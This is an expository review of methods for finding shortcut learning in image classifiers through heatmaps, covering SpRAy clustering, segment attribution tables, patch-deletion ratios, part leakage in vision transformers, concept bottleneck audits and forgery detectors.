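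Averages over a dataset can hide a shortcut too. If 60% of the weight is inside the mask for four-fifths of the pictures, but only 10% for the fifth with a source tag, the average is 50%. That looks reasonable for a small object, so it helps to check the spread of scores and the lowest-scoring pictures.

### Grouping similar heatmaps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs no masks. It sorts heatmaps by similarity, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. It works as follows:

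1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of interest, such as all the horses, with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size and shape, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Link each map to those most like it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. This is spectral clustering.
4. Estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the maps form four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero, so a jump after the fourth suggests four groups.
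5. Look at the maps and pictures in each group and work out what they have in common.

The researchers applied this to the older of their two classifiers, which relied on the source tag. Its heatmaps for horse pictures fell into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding scene. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

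The shortcut had not been apparent from the test scores. On horses, the older classifier's average precision (a measure of how well it ranks horse pictures above others) was 80.5%, close to the neural network's 81.6%. In hindsight, the small gap was a clue, because the older classifier was 12 points behind when averaged over all 20 classes.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Its output changed strongly when the researchers changed the padding. They had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the problem. The padding shortcut is therefore better evidence for SpRAy than the horse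 tag, which they had found from individual heatmaps before running SpRAy.

SpRAy doesn't need anyone to name a suspected shortcut, but a person still has to interpret the groups. They have to recognize that the bright corner is a source tag and decide whether hurdles are acceptable evidence for a horse, which depends on the task.

### Averaging over named parts

SpRAy compares maps by where they are bright, so a shortcut that appears in different places across images can end up in several groups. This is probably why the source tag produced two groups. Hinns and Martens (2025) raise this objection in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* and propose Segment Attribution Tables, which combine maps by what is in the bright region.

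The method needs a heatmap for each picture and a segmentation model, which is a program that outlines parts of a picture and names them. Hinns and Martens used one called DINO-X, which can search for any parts the user lists, such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For each part $S_i$, they average the heatmap over its pixels:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{p \in S_i} M_p$$

Dividing by the number of pixels $|S_i|$ stops large parts from scoring highly just because of their size. If the heatmap contains negative values, the method then takes the absolute value of the average, so strong evidence against a label ranks as high as strong evidence for it. Each part becomes a row in a table, and the last step averages rows with the same name across pictures.

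That last average can include only the pictures that contain the part, or it can include every picture and count the part as zero where it is absent. The two methods can give opposite rankings. Suppose that in 100 pictures the eyes always score 0.2, while a watermark appears in 20 pictures and scores 0.5 in each. The first method gives 0.5 for the watermark and 0.2 for the eyes. The second lowers the watermark to 0.1 and leaves the eyes at 0.2. The first method is better at exposing rare shortcuts, but it can also rank a part first based on only one or two pictures.

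In their main experiment, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras, placing a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures and varying the share of watermarked zebras across training sets. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15% of the training zebras had one. When 25% had one, adding watermarks to the test pictures still changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. As the share rose further, the change grew to 50 points, because the network now classified a picture as a zebra only if it had a watermark.

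Over that last stretch, however, the watermark's average rank among the 12 parts moved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, where 1 is the most important. The table was useful as an early warning, but the rank differed little between a network that made some use of the watermark and one that used nothing else.

The test was also easier than a real search. The researchers put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves, in place of "neck", and computed the tables on test pictures that all had watermarks. An auditor who did not suspect a watermark might never list it. DINO-X can choose the parts itself, but this experiment does not show whether it would have picked out a small piece of text in a corner.

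A second experiment used photographs of six actions, each of which has a typical setting in the training data, such as rock walls for climbing. The researchers trained one network on these pictures and another on data that also included some unusual settings. For the three actions they show, the second network relied more on the person and generally less on rock, water and sea. Yet the person came first in only one of the six rankings, so the second network still relied heavily on the setting.

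That comparison was useful because the scores have no natural scale. An average of 0.5 for "rock" means little without a score from another part or another model to compare it with. A person also has to check the segmentation, since the program may miss a part, mislabel it, or outline a whole animal when only its head is relevant.

### Removing patches one at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use the boxes people drew around objects in ImageNet as rough evidence masks in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They map the influence of each of the 196 patches, $\Delta_k$, by deleting the patch, rerunning the model and recording how far the probability of the correct label falls. This is a variant of occlusion that removes the patch instead of covering it with a grey square, which is possible because a vision transformer can process any number of patches.

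They summarise the map with two ratios. The peak ratio divides the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside it:

$$\text{peak ratio} = \frac{\max_{k\,\text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

The peak ratio divides the largest influence of any patch outside the object's bounding box by the largest influence of any patch inside it. If deleting the most important patch on a bird lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, and deleting the most important background patch lowers it from 0.90 to 0.75, the peak ratio is 0.15/0.10, or 1.5. A peak ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch is outside the box. The average ratio divides the mean influence outside the box by the mean influence inside it.

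The researchers compared three models with the same architecture. One was trained in the usual way, on labelled images. The other two, DINO and MAE, learned first from unlabelled images. DINO matched different views of the same image, and MAE filled in missing patches. The researchers excluded 11,221 images whose bounding boxes covered nearly the whole image. Of the rest, all three models classified 26,317 correctly, and at least one model got the other 12,458 wrong.

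| Training method | Peak ratio, all models correct | Average ratio, all models correct | Peak ratio, at least one model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

On the pictures that every model got right, DINO depended much less on the surroundings than the other two, so the training method matters even when the architecture is the same. Most of that advantage disappeared on the harder pictures. The peak ratio also varied widely between pictures, with standard deviations of 0.64 to 0.76 in the first column, so a model's average is a poor guide to any one prediction.

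The peak ratio also has a baseline problem. If a box covers 20 of the 196 patches and the influences are random, the most influential patch will be outside the box 90% of the time, because most patches are. For the model trained on labelled pictures, the peak ratio averaged 0.88 for boxes of up to 40 patches and 0.51 for boxes of more than 120, while the average ratio rose from 0.37 to 0.64. Kang and colleagues conclude that the peak ratio is better at detecting shortcuts around small objects. Some of the difference may come from the number of patches inside and outside the box, and shuffling the influences within each picture would show how much.

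The same concern applies to the list of worst classes. Among correctly classified pictures, the same three classes of tiny objects had the highest peak ratios for all three models: the space bar, the puck and the ping-pong ball. The models may well recognise a puck by the players and the ice, which would be a shortcut if the task is to recognise the object itself. But the pictures of space bars look almost the same as pictures of typewriter keyboards, a separate class, so the problem there is partly in the labels. For rapeseed, some boxes enclose a few plants and others the whole field. The researchers looked through several hundred high-scoring pictures and found real shortcuts, such as watermarks, mixed in with annotation problems like these. They describe the ratios as a proxy for reliance on shortcuts, and have not tested them on pictures where the shortcut is known.

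Like other forms of occlusion, deleting one patch at a time can miss a shortcut that covers a large area, such as a lake.

Computing the map takes 197 runs of the model per picture, so Kang and colleagues checked whether maps needing less computation would give similar results. They recomputed the peak ratios from attention maps and correlated them with the originals. On correctly classified pictures, the correlation was 0.61 for DINO, 0.31 for the model trained on labelled pictures and 0.29 for MAE. With Grad-CAM, it was between 0.20 and 0.33. An overlap score from one kind of map therefore cannot replace a score from another, even when the model, pictures and boxes are the same.

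### Comparing maps from three models

A low overlap score shows that a map is bright outside the evidence, but not which shortcut is responsible. Achara, Manickam and colleagues address this in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026) by training other models for comparison. Their method requires the auditor to name a suspected attribute in advance, such as the patient's sex in a set of chest X-rays, and to have labels for it.

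The method compares the audited model with two others of the same design. The reference model predicts the same label as the audited model, such as fluid around the lungs, but learns from data in which that label is roughly uncorrelated with the patient's sex. The attribute model learns from the same balanced data to predict sex. If the audited model uses sex as a shortcut, its heatmaps should resemble those of the attribute model.

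Some resemblance is likely anyway, since all three models may respond to the middle of the picture. The method therefore divides each map into a grid, ranks the cells by brightness, and computes a partial correlation, which measures how far two maps agree beyond what a third explains. Write $r_{ma}$ for the correlation between the ranks of the audited model and the attribute model, $r_{mb}$ for the audited and reference models, and $r_{ab}$ for the attribute and reference models. The shortcut score for a picture is then:

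$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{r_{ma} - r_{mb}\,r_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{mb}^2)(1 - r_{ab}^2)}}$$

If the three correlations are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.50. If $r_{ma}$ were 0.2, the score would be zero, because the reference model would account for all the resemblance. Swapping the roles of the attribute and reference models gives a task score, which is 0.35 in the first case.

Each score is a sum of contributions from the cells of the grid, so it can be drawn as a map of the cells that raise it. The last step groups the pictures using both their shortcut maps and their task maps. The researchers mainly used non-negative matrix factorisation, which treats each picture as a mixture of a few basic patterns, in this case eight. An earlier version averaged everything into one map per dataset, which could hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures.

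Achara and colleagues tested the method on five datasets in which they deliberately made an attribute correlate with the label. In a set of celebrity faces, for example, the label was blond hair, the attribute was gender, and most of the blond people in the training data were women. In one of the resulting groups, the ten most typical pictures were 90% men and 80% blond, and the model got 90% of them wrong, as one would expect if it used gender to predict hair colour. This example is not typical, because the paper's main figures show the two groups out of eight with the highest error rates.

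The researchers also compared the maps with evidence masks, using one vision transformer for each of two datasets. In Waterbirds, the bird covers 13.4% of the picture on average, and between 56% and 61% of the top tenth of cells in the task maps overlapped it, depending on the group. In the X-rays, the lungs cover 24.1%, and the overlap ranged from 27% to 55%. The lowest figure is barely above what a uniform map would give, so the "task" map for that group does not clearly highlight the lungs. The shortcut maps overlapped the masks by at most 10%, which is below the uniform-map level on both datasets.

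To find out whether the groups help to locate errors, the researchers split the test pictures in half. They measured each group's error rate on one half and used it to rank the pictures in the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of pictures contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and model, where a random choice would contain 20%. But simply picking the pictures with the lowest task scores usually worked better, as the results for vision transformers show:

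| Dataset | Errors found with groups | Errors found with low task scores | Errors found with high shortcut scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 63.5% | 64.8% | 36.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 57.1% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
| Waterbirds | 48.1% | 46.2% | 29.8% |
| Tissue samples | 43.4% | 55.3% | 17.1% |
| Skin lesions | 40.2% | 44.2% | 20.7% |

For convolutional networks, the low task score did better on all five datasets. A version of the groups that also uses the cells that lower each score did slightly better than the low task score in most cases. The high shortcut score was no better than chance on tissue samples and skin lesions, where the attribute was the source of the picture. Low resemblance to the reference model thus predicted errors better than high resemblance to the attribute model. The groups are useful mainly because they give a person something to look at. The researchers also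 used them to suppress shortcut regions inside the trained networks.

The groups need careful interpretation because a cell counts towards the shortcut score whether the audited and attribute models both rank it higher than the reference model would predict or both rank it lower. A bright cell may therefore be one that gets little attention from both models. The researchers also warn against reading the maps as proof of what causes a prediction. The grid relies on each cell showing roughly the same thing in every picture, which is a reasonable assumption for faces and chest X-rays but less so for birds, which can be anywhere in the picture.

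The greater limitation is that someone has to suspect the right attribute. Nobody suspected the source tag on the horse pictures, so nobody would have trained a model to predict it. Achara and colleagues suggest using other tools to propose attributes, then testing them one at a time. Each test requires enough exceptions to build a balanced training set, and these can be scarce. Even among the celebrity faces, the researchers found only 1,374 blond men for a group that was meant to have 2,500. The wolf and husky photographs had no exceptions, so testing for snow with this method would have required new pictures.

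## Object parts in fine-grained classifiers

Most evidence masks surround a whole object, which is adequate for telling birds from bicycles. In a fine-grained bird classifier, however, every class is a bird, and similar species look the same over most of their bodies. The evidence that separates them is often a part a person can point to, such as a beak or a wing bar, whereas in camera recognition the evidence covers the whole picture. A classifier can therefore rely on the bird and still use the wrong part of it.

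### What a good map should show

The Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in wing colour. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows Grad-CAM maps for both species, computed on a picture of a Blue Grosbeak. The Blue Grosbeak map highlights the blue body, and the Grandala map is nearly identical. Both maps may be faithful, since a blue body raises the score for both species, but neither shows why the network predicted one over the other.

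Finer-CAM explains the difference between two class scores instead. From Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k^c$ for feature map $k$ and class $c$, it subtracts a fraction $\gamma$ of the weight for a similar class $d$:

$$\alpha_k^{c,d} = \alpha_k^c - \gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

Suppose a "blue body" feature map has a weight of 1.0 for both the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, and a "wing colour" feature map has a weight of 0.4 for the Grosbeak and −0.2 for the Grandala. With $\gamma$ at 0.6, the researchers' default, the Grosbeak's weight for "blue body" falls to 0.4 and its weight for "wing colour" rises to 0.52. On the real image, the new attention map highlighted the wing.

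A test on CUB-200-2011 compared Finer-CAM with Grad-CAM by covering the 5% of pixels that were brightest in each map and measuring how much more the probability of the correct species fell than that of its closest competitor. The difference was 10.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 11.2 with Finer-CAM, a small gain. The classifier used to make the maps identified only 58% of the birds correctly.

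The map also changes with the species used for comparison. When researchers compared the Andean Siskin, a finch, with three similar species, the map highlighted the wing for one, the head for another and the back for the third. A species therefore has no single correct part for a map to highlight.

Subtraction removes any background that the two species share. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it can hide shortcuts. If a network uses a beach to separate two shorebirds from all the other species, a map that compares only those two will not highlight the beach. Ordinary Grad-CAM could still highlight it, so both maps are worth computing.

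### Where people look

In *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification*, Rong, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded which parts people use to tell similar birds apart. Their 25 participants had no special knowledge of birds. Each participant studied one picture from each of two similar species for as long as they liked, then saw another picture for three seconds and chose its species. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. Five participants viewed each picture in CUB, and the researchers turned the recordings into heatmaps that are brighter where people looked longer. The resulting dataset is called CUB-GHA.

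To check that people looked at useful parts, the researchers used CUB's attribute labels to work out which of seven body parts differs most between the two species. People had looked longest at this part in 84.4% of pictures, and it was among their top four in 98.3%. Choosing parts at random would give 14% and 57%. Guessing the same part every time would be a tougher comparison, because the calculation adds up differences and therefore favours parts with many listed attributes.

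The researchers also compared gaze with maps from a trained network. They used each to select 5% of the pixels in every picture, then trained a new network on only those pixels. It reached 81% accuracy with the pixels chosen by gaze and about 70% with those chosen by the network's maps. Some of this lead may come from the set-up, because where people looked depended on the pair of species they were comparing, so the position of the remaining pixels could itself hint at the answer. Over the full range of pixel counts, the lead was much smaller, at 0.716 for gaze and 0.706 for Grad-CAM.

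Gaze is a standard for where the evidence lies, not for whether a map is faithful. In one picture, an ordinary network mistook an Orange Crowned Warbler for a Nashville Warbler, and its map highlighted the belly, which is yellow in both species, instead of the throat, which distinguishes them. If the network really used the belly, a faithful map should highlight it, and the mismatch with the throat reveals the problem. Checking only whether the map fell on the bird would have missed this.

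People can also look at the wrong part. A network trained with the gaze data mistook a Caspian Tern for an Elegant Tern. Its map highlighted the feet, as the human map did. The beak would have been better evidence for telling these two species apart, whereas foot colour helps to separate a Caspian Tern from a Common Tern.

The extra training used close-up crops of the places people had looked at and raised accuracy from 85.6% to 88.0%. Crops chosen by Grad-CAM raised it to 87.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on human attention.

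### Shortcuts on the object itself

A shortcut can go unnoticed even when the map highlights the right part, because the map shows where the network responds but not what it responds to. The network may be responding to colour, for example. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied colour in *Coping with Change* using CDLT, their collection of plant photographs covering 258 classes and taken over 47 consecutive months. Many of the plants change colour with the seasons, but experts tell some of them apart by the structure of the leaf tips and stems, which is more stable.

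The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps for a convolutional network trained on these pictures. One plant had green tops in most of its training pictures. When a test picture also showed green tops, the map highlighted the right region and the network identified the plant correctly. When the tops had turned red, the map highlighted the background and irrelevant green leaves instead, and the network misidentified the plant. A second plant was green or light yellow in its training pictures. When it changed colour, the map highlighted only the areas that still had colours like those in training.

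Someone who saw only the maps for green plants would have concluded that the network had learned the right feature. The researchers found the shortcut only when they compared maps for the same plant in different colours. A reviewer can make the same comparison for any property of the object that varies while the label stays fixed, such as pose or lighting.

The maps come from a few selected pictures, but the accuracy figures support the same conclusion. The researchers rebuilt the dataset so that three-quarters of the training pictures of each plant came from winter and spring. A standard vision transformer was 76.0% accurate on the original dataset and 68.4% accurate on the rebuilt one. Seasons also change a plant's shape and surroundings, so colour may not explain the whole difference.

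A classifier can use a shortcut on the object whether or not it also relies on the background. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, tested 16 models on matching photographs of the same individual. They compared each model's score on the animal alone with its score on the background alone, where an image generator had filled in the space left by the animal. They also measured the similarity each model assigned to an animal and its mirror image, which shows a coat that no jaguar has, because the spots on a jaguar's left and right sides form different patterns.

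EVA-02, a large transformer, scored 66% as well on the background as on the animal, and gave mirror images a similarity of 0.997 out of 1. For MiewID-MSv2, a model trained on wildlife, the figures were 52% and 0.752. Across the 15 neural networks tested, the rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. The mirror measure also needs a baseline, since a model might give a high similarity to any two jaguars.

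### Two recent audits

Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, measured how much of a map falls on informative parts of a bird. They trained one vision transformer only on CUB's species labels, and another first to write captions describing the bird and then on the labels. Both reached about 85% accuracy.

For each map, they computed the share of weight on the background and a "keypoint emphasis ratio". The ratio divides the average brightness around annotated parts, such as the beak and wings, by the average brightness on the rest of the bird. A value of 1 means the map is, on average, as bright around those parts as on the rest of the bird.

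| Training | Map | Weight on background | Keypoint emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Gradient-weighted rollout | 69% | 1.13 |
| Captions first | Gradient-weighted rollout | 61% | 1.22 |
| Labels only | Attention rollout | 61% | 1.10 |
| Captions first | Attention rollout | 56% | 1.11 |

The birds are small. If they fill about as much of the picture as those in Waterbirds, a uniform map would put about 87% of its weight on the background. These maps put less there, so on that assumption they favour the bird, despite their high background shares.

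The emphasis ratios are harder to explain, because telling 200 species apart is difficult without local details, yet the maps barely favour the annotated parts. The networks may use other details, or the maps, with only 14 by 14 cells each, may be too coarse to show the details the networks use.

Pretraining on captions lowered the background share on both kinds of map, and did so again on photographs of cats and dogs. But when Kibria and Lafond switched to a larger transformer trained only on labels, the background share fell from 69% to 65% with gradient-weighted rollout and rose from 61% to 69% with plain rollout.

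Attention maps are similarly hard to interpret in skin-lesion studies. In *PEFT-MedSAM* (2026), the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the lesion in 510 of 519 pictures. Because the network's task was to outline the lesion, a high score is expected and is little evidence about how classifiers behave. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++ maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of pictures from HAM10000, a standard collection of skin lesions, and attributes this to the map's strong response to sharp edges. It also cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers removed the lesion from the picture, so some networks do use cues outside the lesion. The map alone cannot show whether a classifier relied on the ruler or the mapping method merely responded to the ruler's edges.

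### Information that leaks between parts

All these comparisons treat a bright spot on the beak as a sign that the network uses the beak. This assumes that the network's features at each part of the image mainly describe that part. The assumption may not hold for vision transformers, because their patches exchange information in every layer.

Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption directly in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. Metonymy is a figure of speech in which one thing stands for another related to it, as when "the crown" means the monarchy. The researchers use the word for features of one part that carry information about the whole object.

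They first used a part-discovery program to divide each bird into regions such as the head and wing. For each region, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict attributes of the whole bird, such as beak shape and wing colour, from that region's features alone. If the features were local, head features should predict head attributes much better than wing features do. The part specificity score measures this gap for a part $g$:

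$$PS_g = \frac{1}{|K_g^+|}\sum_{k \in K_g^+} \text{mAP}_g^k - \frac{1}{|K_g^-|}\sum_{k \in K_g^-} \text{mAP}_g^k$$

Here $K_g^+$ is the set of regions that match the part and $K_g^-$ is the set of all other regions. The mean average precision, $\text{mAP}_g^k$, measures how well features from region $k$ predict the attributes of part $g$. If head features score 0.40 on head attributes and features from other regions average 0.38, the specificity of the head is 0.02. The overall score is the average specificity over all parts.

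A low score does not prove leakage, because parts of real birds resemble each other. Someone who saw only a black wing could often guess that the head was black too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers computed the features in two ways:

- **Late masking** runs the network on the whole picture and then averages the final patch tokens inside the region. By then, these tokens may contain information from anywhere in the picture.
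- **Early masking** blocks attention between regions in every layer. Each region gets its own CLS token, which can take in information only from patches in that region.

With early masking, wing features can predict the head only through real resemblance between the two. Any further success under late masking points to leakage. The results for three generations of DINO were:

| Model | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
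|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |

With late masking, features from a bird's wing predicted head attributes almost as well as features from the head did. For DINOv3, the matching part led by an average of only 0.019. Early masking raised specificity in every model that could be tested both ways. The reported increase on birds is about threefold, but that fits only DINOv3 well, and the average over the seven models is closer to twofold. On faces, the increase is about eightfold. Wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling, so a network given only the mouth has little information for predicting the hat.

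Models designed to keep features local did not solve the problem. The segmentation model SAM had the best late-masking score on faces, 0.094, far below the 0.24 to 0.27 that other models reached with early masking.

The linear classifier also appears to receive different inputs in the two set-ups, an average of patch tokens in one and a CLS token in the other, so masking may not account for the whole gap. The test shows only that the wing features contain information about the head, and a species classifier built on those features might not use it.

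An attention map can highlight one part of an object when the prediction depends on another. For example, if a bird classifier gives most of its attention to the patches on the beak, and the tokens there also contain the colour of the tail, the map will highlight the beak even if the prediction depends on the tail. Grad-CAM has the same weakness when it uses late layers, since it shows where the useful features are, not which part of the picture they came from. Occlusion is less prone to this problem because it changes the picture itself, so covering the tail would lower the score if the prediction depended on it.

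### Processing each part separately

Aniraj and colleagues propose a two-stage network to prevent the leakage. The first stage passes the whole image through a frozen transformer and sorts the patches into parts. The second stage, another transformer, uses early masking to process each part separately and predicts attributes from each one.

The two stages are difficult to train together. Sharp masks, in which a patch is either in a part or not, prevent leakage but also block the gradients that would improve the masks. Soft masks let gradients through but leak information. The method therefore uses sharp masks to compute the predictions and soft masks to compute the gradients, a technique called a straight-through estimator.

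Compared with a one-stage network, this raised part specificity from 0.035 to 0.056 on birds and from 0.017 to 0.167 on faces. The discovered parts also matched the annotated ones better, rising from 50 to 74 on birds and from 49 to 98 on faces, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. Without leakage, a small patch of a part is no longer enough to predict the attributes, so the masks have to grow to cover the whole part.

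On chest X-rays, the researchers checked how often the region that most strongly predicted a finding overlapped the area that radiologists had marked. The rate rose from 58% to 76% with the new masks. Part of this improvement may be due to the new masks' larger size, since any overlap counts. They covered both lungs, while the one-stage masks often covered only the left one.

The two-stage network is about half as fast, processing 143 images per second instead of 310. It also loses accuracy if it relies only on the isolated parts:

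| Network | Birds | Faces | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Two stages, isolated parts only | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Two stages, outputs added together | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

The figures for birds and faces are mean average precision, and those for X-rays are the area under the ROC curve, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The small loss on birds suggests each part contains nearly enough information to predict its own attributes. The larger losses elsewhere suggest the one-stage network was relying on context.

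Aniraj and colleagues argue that adding the two stages' outputs avoids a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the first stage's output still comes from features that leak, so the combined prediction no longer depends only on isolated parts. The version of the network that gains accuracy is therefore not the one that guarantees locality. Some of the gain could also come from training a whole transformer in the second stage, since the one-stage network keeps its transformer frozen.

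### When the head stands in for the rest of the bird

A network can still use the wrong part when leakage is blocked. This is clearest in concept bottleneck models, which predict named attributes such as "curved beak" and then use them to predict the species. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues covered parts of the birds in CUB and measured how much the attribute predictions changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, covering the relevant part changed them by an average of 0.113, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. With the tail covered, one model still predicted the tail's colour, presumably from the body or head.

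In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) built a version of the concept bottleneck model in which each attribute score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace every score to its exact source without information leaking in from elsewhere. They then checked whether each score peaked within a set distance of the right part of the bird, 15% of the diagonal of the box around it. Scores for head attributes did so 80% of the time, but scores for body attributes did so only 18% of the time. The network was mostly predicting body, wing and tail attributes from the head.

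This happens because, in the version of CUB usually used for these models, every picture of a species has the same attribute labels, even if the tail isn't visible. Any feature that identifies the species therefore predicts all its attributes, and the head identifies the species well. The head is legitimate evidence for the species, but a model that uses it to predict "brown wing" has learned a shortcut.

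A blurring test supported this interpretation. On a scale from −1 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the scores of head attributes by 0.755 on average and those of other attributes by only 0.135.

Restricting the network to small patches also lowered accuracy. A simple classifier identified the species from the attribute scores 43% of the time, down from 72% with a standard network that sees the whole picture. The 43% may be closer to what the attributes themselves support, since classifiers given the human annotations for each picture reached only about 37%.

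When Saralajew and colleagues trained the patch-based network on those separate annotations instead, the peaks moved towards the correct parts. The success rate fell from 80% to 59% for head attributes and rose from 18% to 46% for body attributes. It was still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

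## Forgery detectors that look at objects instead of tampering

An attention map that is bright on the bird is at least partly reassuring for a bird classifier, but it is a reason for suspicion in a forgery detector, because genuine and forged pictures both contain birds. The detector is meant to use the traces that tampering leaves, and these can be anywhere in the picture, including plain background. If someone removes a person from a photograph, for example, the tampered region shows the wall or grass that the editing software filled in.

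Many detectors start from networks pretrained to recognise objects or match photographs with captions. Such a network should give the same answer for a dog whether the photograph is sharp, slightly noisy or recompressed, so pretraining rewards strong responses to faces, animals and people but does little to encourage sensitivity to fine noise. If the forged pictures in the training data share a kind of object, the detector can use its existing feature for that object to identify forgeries.

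### How training data make objects predictive

Splicing means pasting part of one photograph into another. A splicing detector usually outputs a mask that marks the pasted region. Bi and Liang (2023), in *GreatSplicing*, argue that the standard training sets contain too few kinds of pasted content, so networks learn the content instead of the traces. Their own dataset, also called GreatSplicing, has far more kinds:

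| Dataset | Spliced pictures | Kinds of pasted content |
|---|---|---|
| DEFACTO | 105,000 | 7 |
| FantasticReality | 14,546 | 10 |
| NIST16 | 288 | Fewer than 20 |
| CASIA 2.0 | 1,849 | Fewer than 30 |
| GreatSplicing | 5,000 | 335 |

On average, DEFACTO has 15,000 pictures for each kind of content and GreatSplicing has 15. This matters because a network can learn to recognize the content instead of the tampering. Suppose 1,000 training pictures contain a bus, and in 800 of them someone pasted the bus in. A network that marks every bus as spliced is right 80% of the time without examining any edges.

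Bi and Liang trained five networks on each of three datasets and ran them on 700 authentic pictures from the same dataset, where the correct output is an empty mask. The networks wrongly marked 1.2% to 7.0% of the picture area when trained on CASIA, 6.3% to 11.2% when trained on FantasticReality, and 0.5% to 2.8% when trained on GreatSplicing. The example pictures fit the explanation well. Networks trained on CASIA, where the same sky is pasted into several pictures, tended to mark skies, and those trained on FantasticReality, where buses are one of the ten kinds of content, tended to mark buses.

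The comparison has some weaknesses. Each network was tested on authentic pictures only from its own dataset, so the networks differed in their test pictures as well as their training. The CASIA networks were also trained on fewer pictures than the others, 1,320 compared with 3,500. A network that rarely marks anything as tampered would also do well on authentic pictures while missing most forgeries.

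A second experiment deals with the last two problems. Bi and Liang trained the networks on 1,320 pictures from either CASIA or GreatSplicing and tested them on spliced pictures from two other datasets. All five networks did better on both datasets after training on GreatSplicing than after training on CASIA. The best network, RRU-Net, improved its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.234 to 0.390 on one dataset and from 0.337 to 0.411 on the other.

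The variety of objects may not explain the whole improvement. People made the GreatSplicing forgeries by hand from high-resolution photographs, and 2,113 of the 5,000 pasted regions are random shapes with no recognisable content. Those shapes may matter as much as the 335 categories, since a network can't find them by looking for objects.

### Early maps of forgery detectors

Du, Pentyala and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Generalizable Deepfake Detection with Locality-Aware AutoEncoder*, used heatmaps to investigate why detectors fail on new kinds of forgery. They trained six existing detectors on pictures from one forgery method and tested them on pictures from another method for the same task. Half of the pictures were fake, so guessing would give 50%. The results for XceptionNet, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, were typical:

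| Task | Method seen in training | Accuracy | Unseen method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating faces in videos | Face2Face | 98.0% | FaceSwap | 49.9% |
| Changing facial attributes | StarGAN | 100.0% | Glow | 49.7% |
| Filling in a region | G&L | 99.9% | ContextAtten | 50.2% |

Across the six detectors and three tasks, 14 of the 18 results on unseen methods were within three percentage points of chance.

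Grad-CAM maps for two of the detectors often highlighted regions that the forger had not meant to change. They highlighted the collar or forehead in manipulated faces, the wings in a picture of an eagle with a filled-in neck, and the eyes in faces with altered hair or beards. Du and colleagues concluded that the detectors had learned superficial patterns that happen to work on the first forgery method.

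The accuracy figures could also come from a detector that uses real traces of forgery left by only one method, such as StarGAN's particular upsampling pattern. Such a detector would also score nearly 100% on StarGAN and 50% on Glow. The maps can't easily show which explanation is right for StarGAN, because it passes the whole photograph through a generator, even when only the hair is meant to change. The eyes in the output are therefore generated too, and a detector that responds to them may be using legitimate evidence. The collar is a better example of a shortcut, since the face manipulations leave the background unchanged.

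Zhuo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Adversarial Training incorporating Forgery Attention for Image Forgery Localization*, blamed the design of the networks. Several systems for locating tampering had borrowed attention modules from object detection, and Zhuo and colleagues argued that these modules respond to whatever object stands out. In one example, someone had tampered with the background behind two people, but the map from an ordinary attention module was brightest on the people. In another, the forgery was a flower, but the module also responded strongly to some genuine birds.

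Their alternative first applies high-pass filters, which remove smooth content and keep fine noise, then computes attention from the noise. In the picture of the two people, its attention map was brighter on the background.

Two pictures show that an attention module can favour objects over tampering, but they don't show how often it does. The maps also show activity in the middle of the network, so later layers might still mark the right pixels. Adding the noise-based module raised the F1 score from 0.878 to 0.890 on a large test set, but this modest gain is relative to a network with no attention module, not one with the ordinary module.

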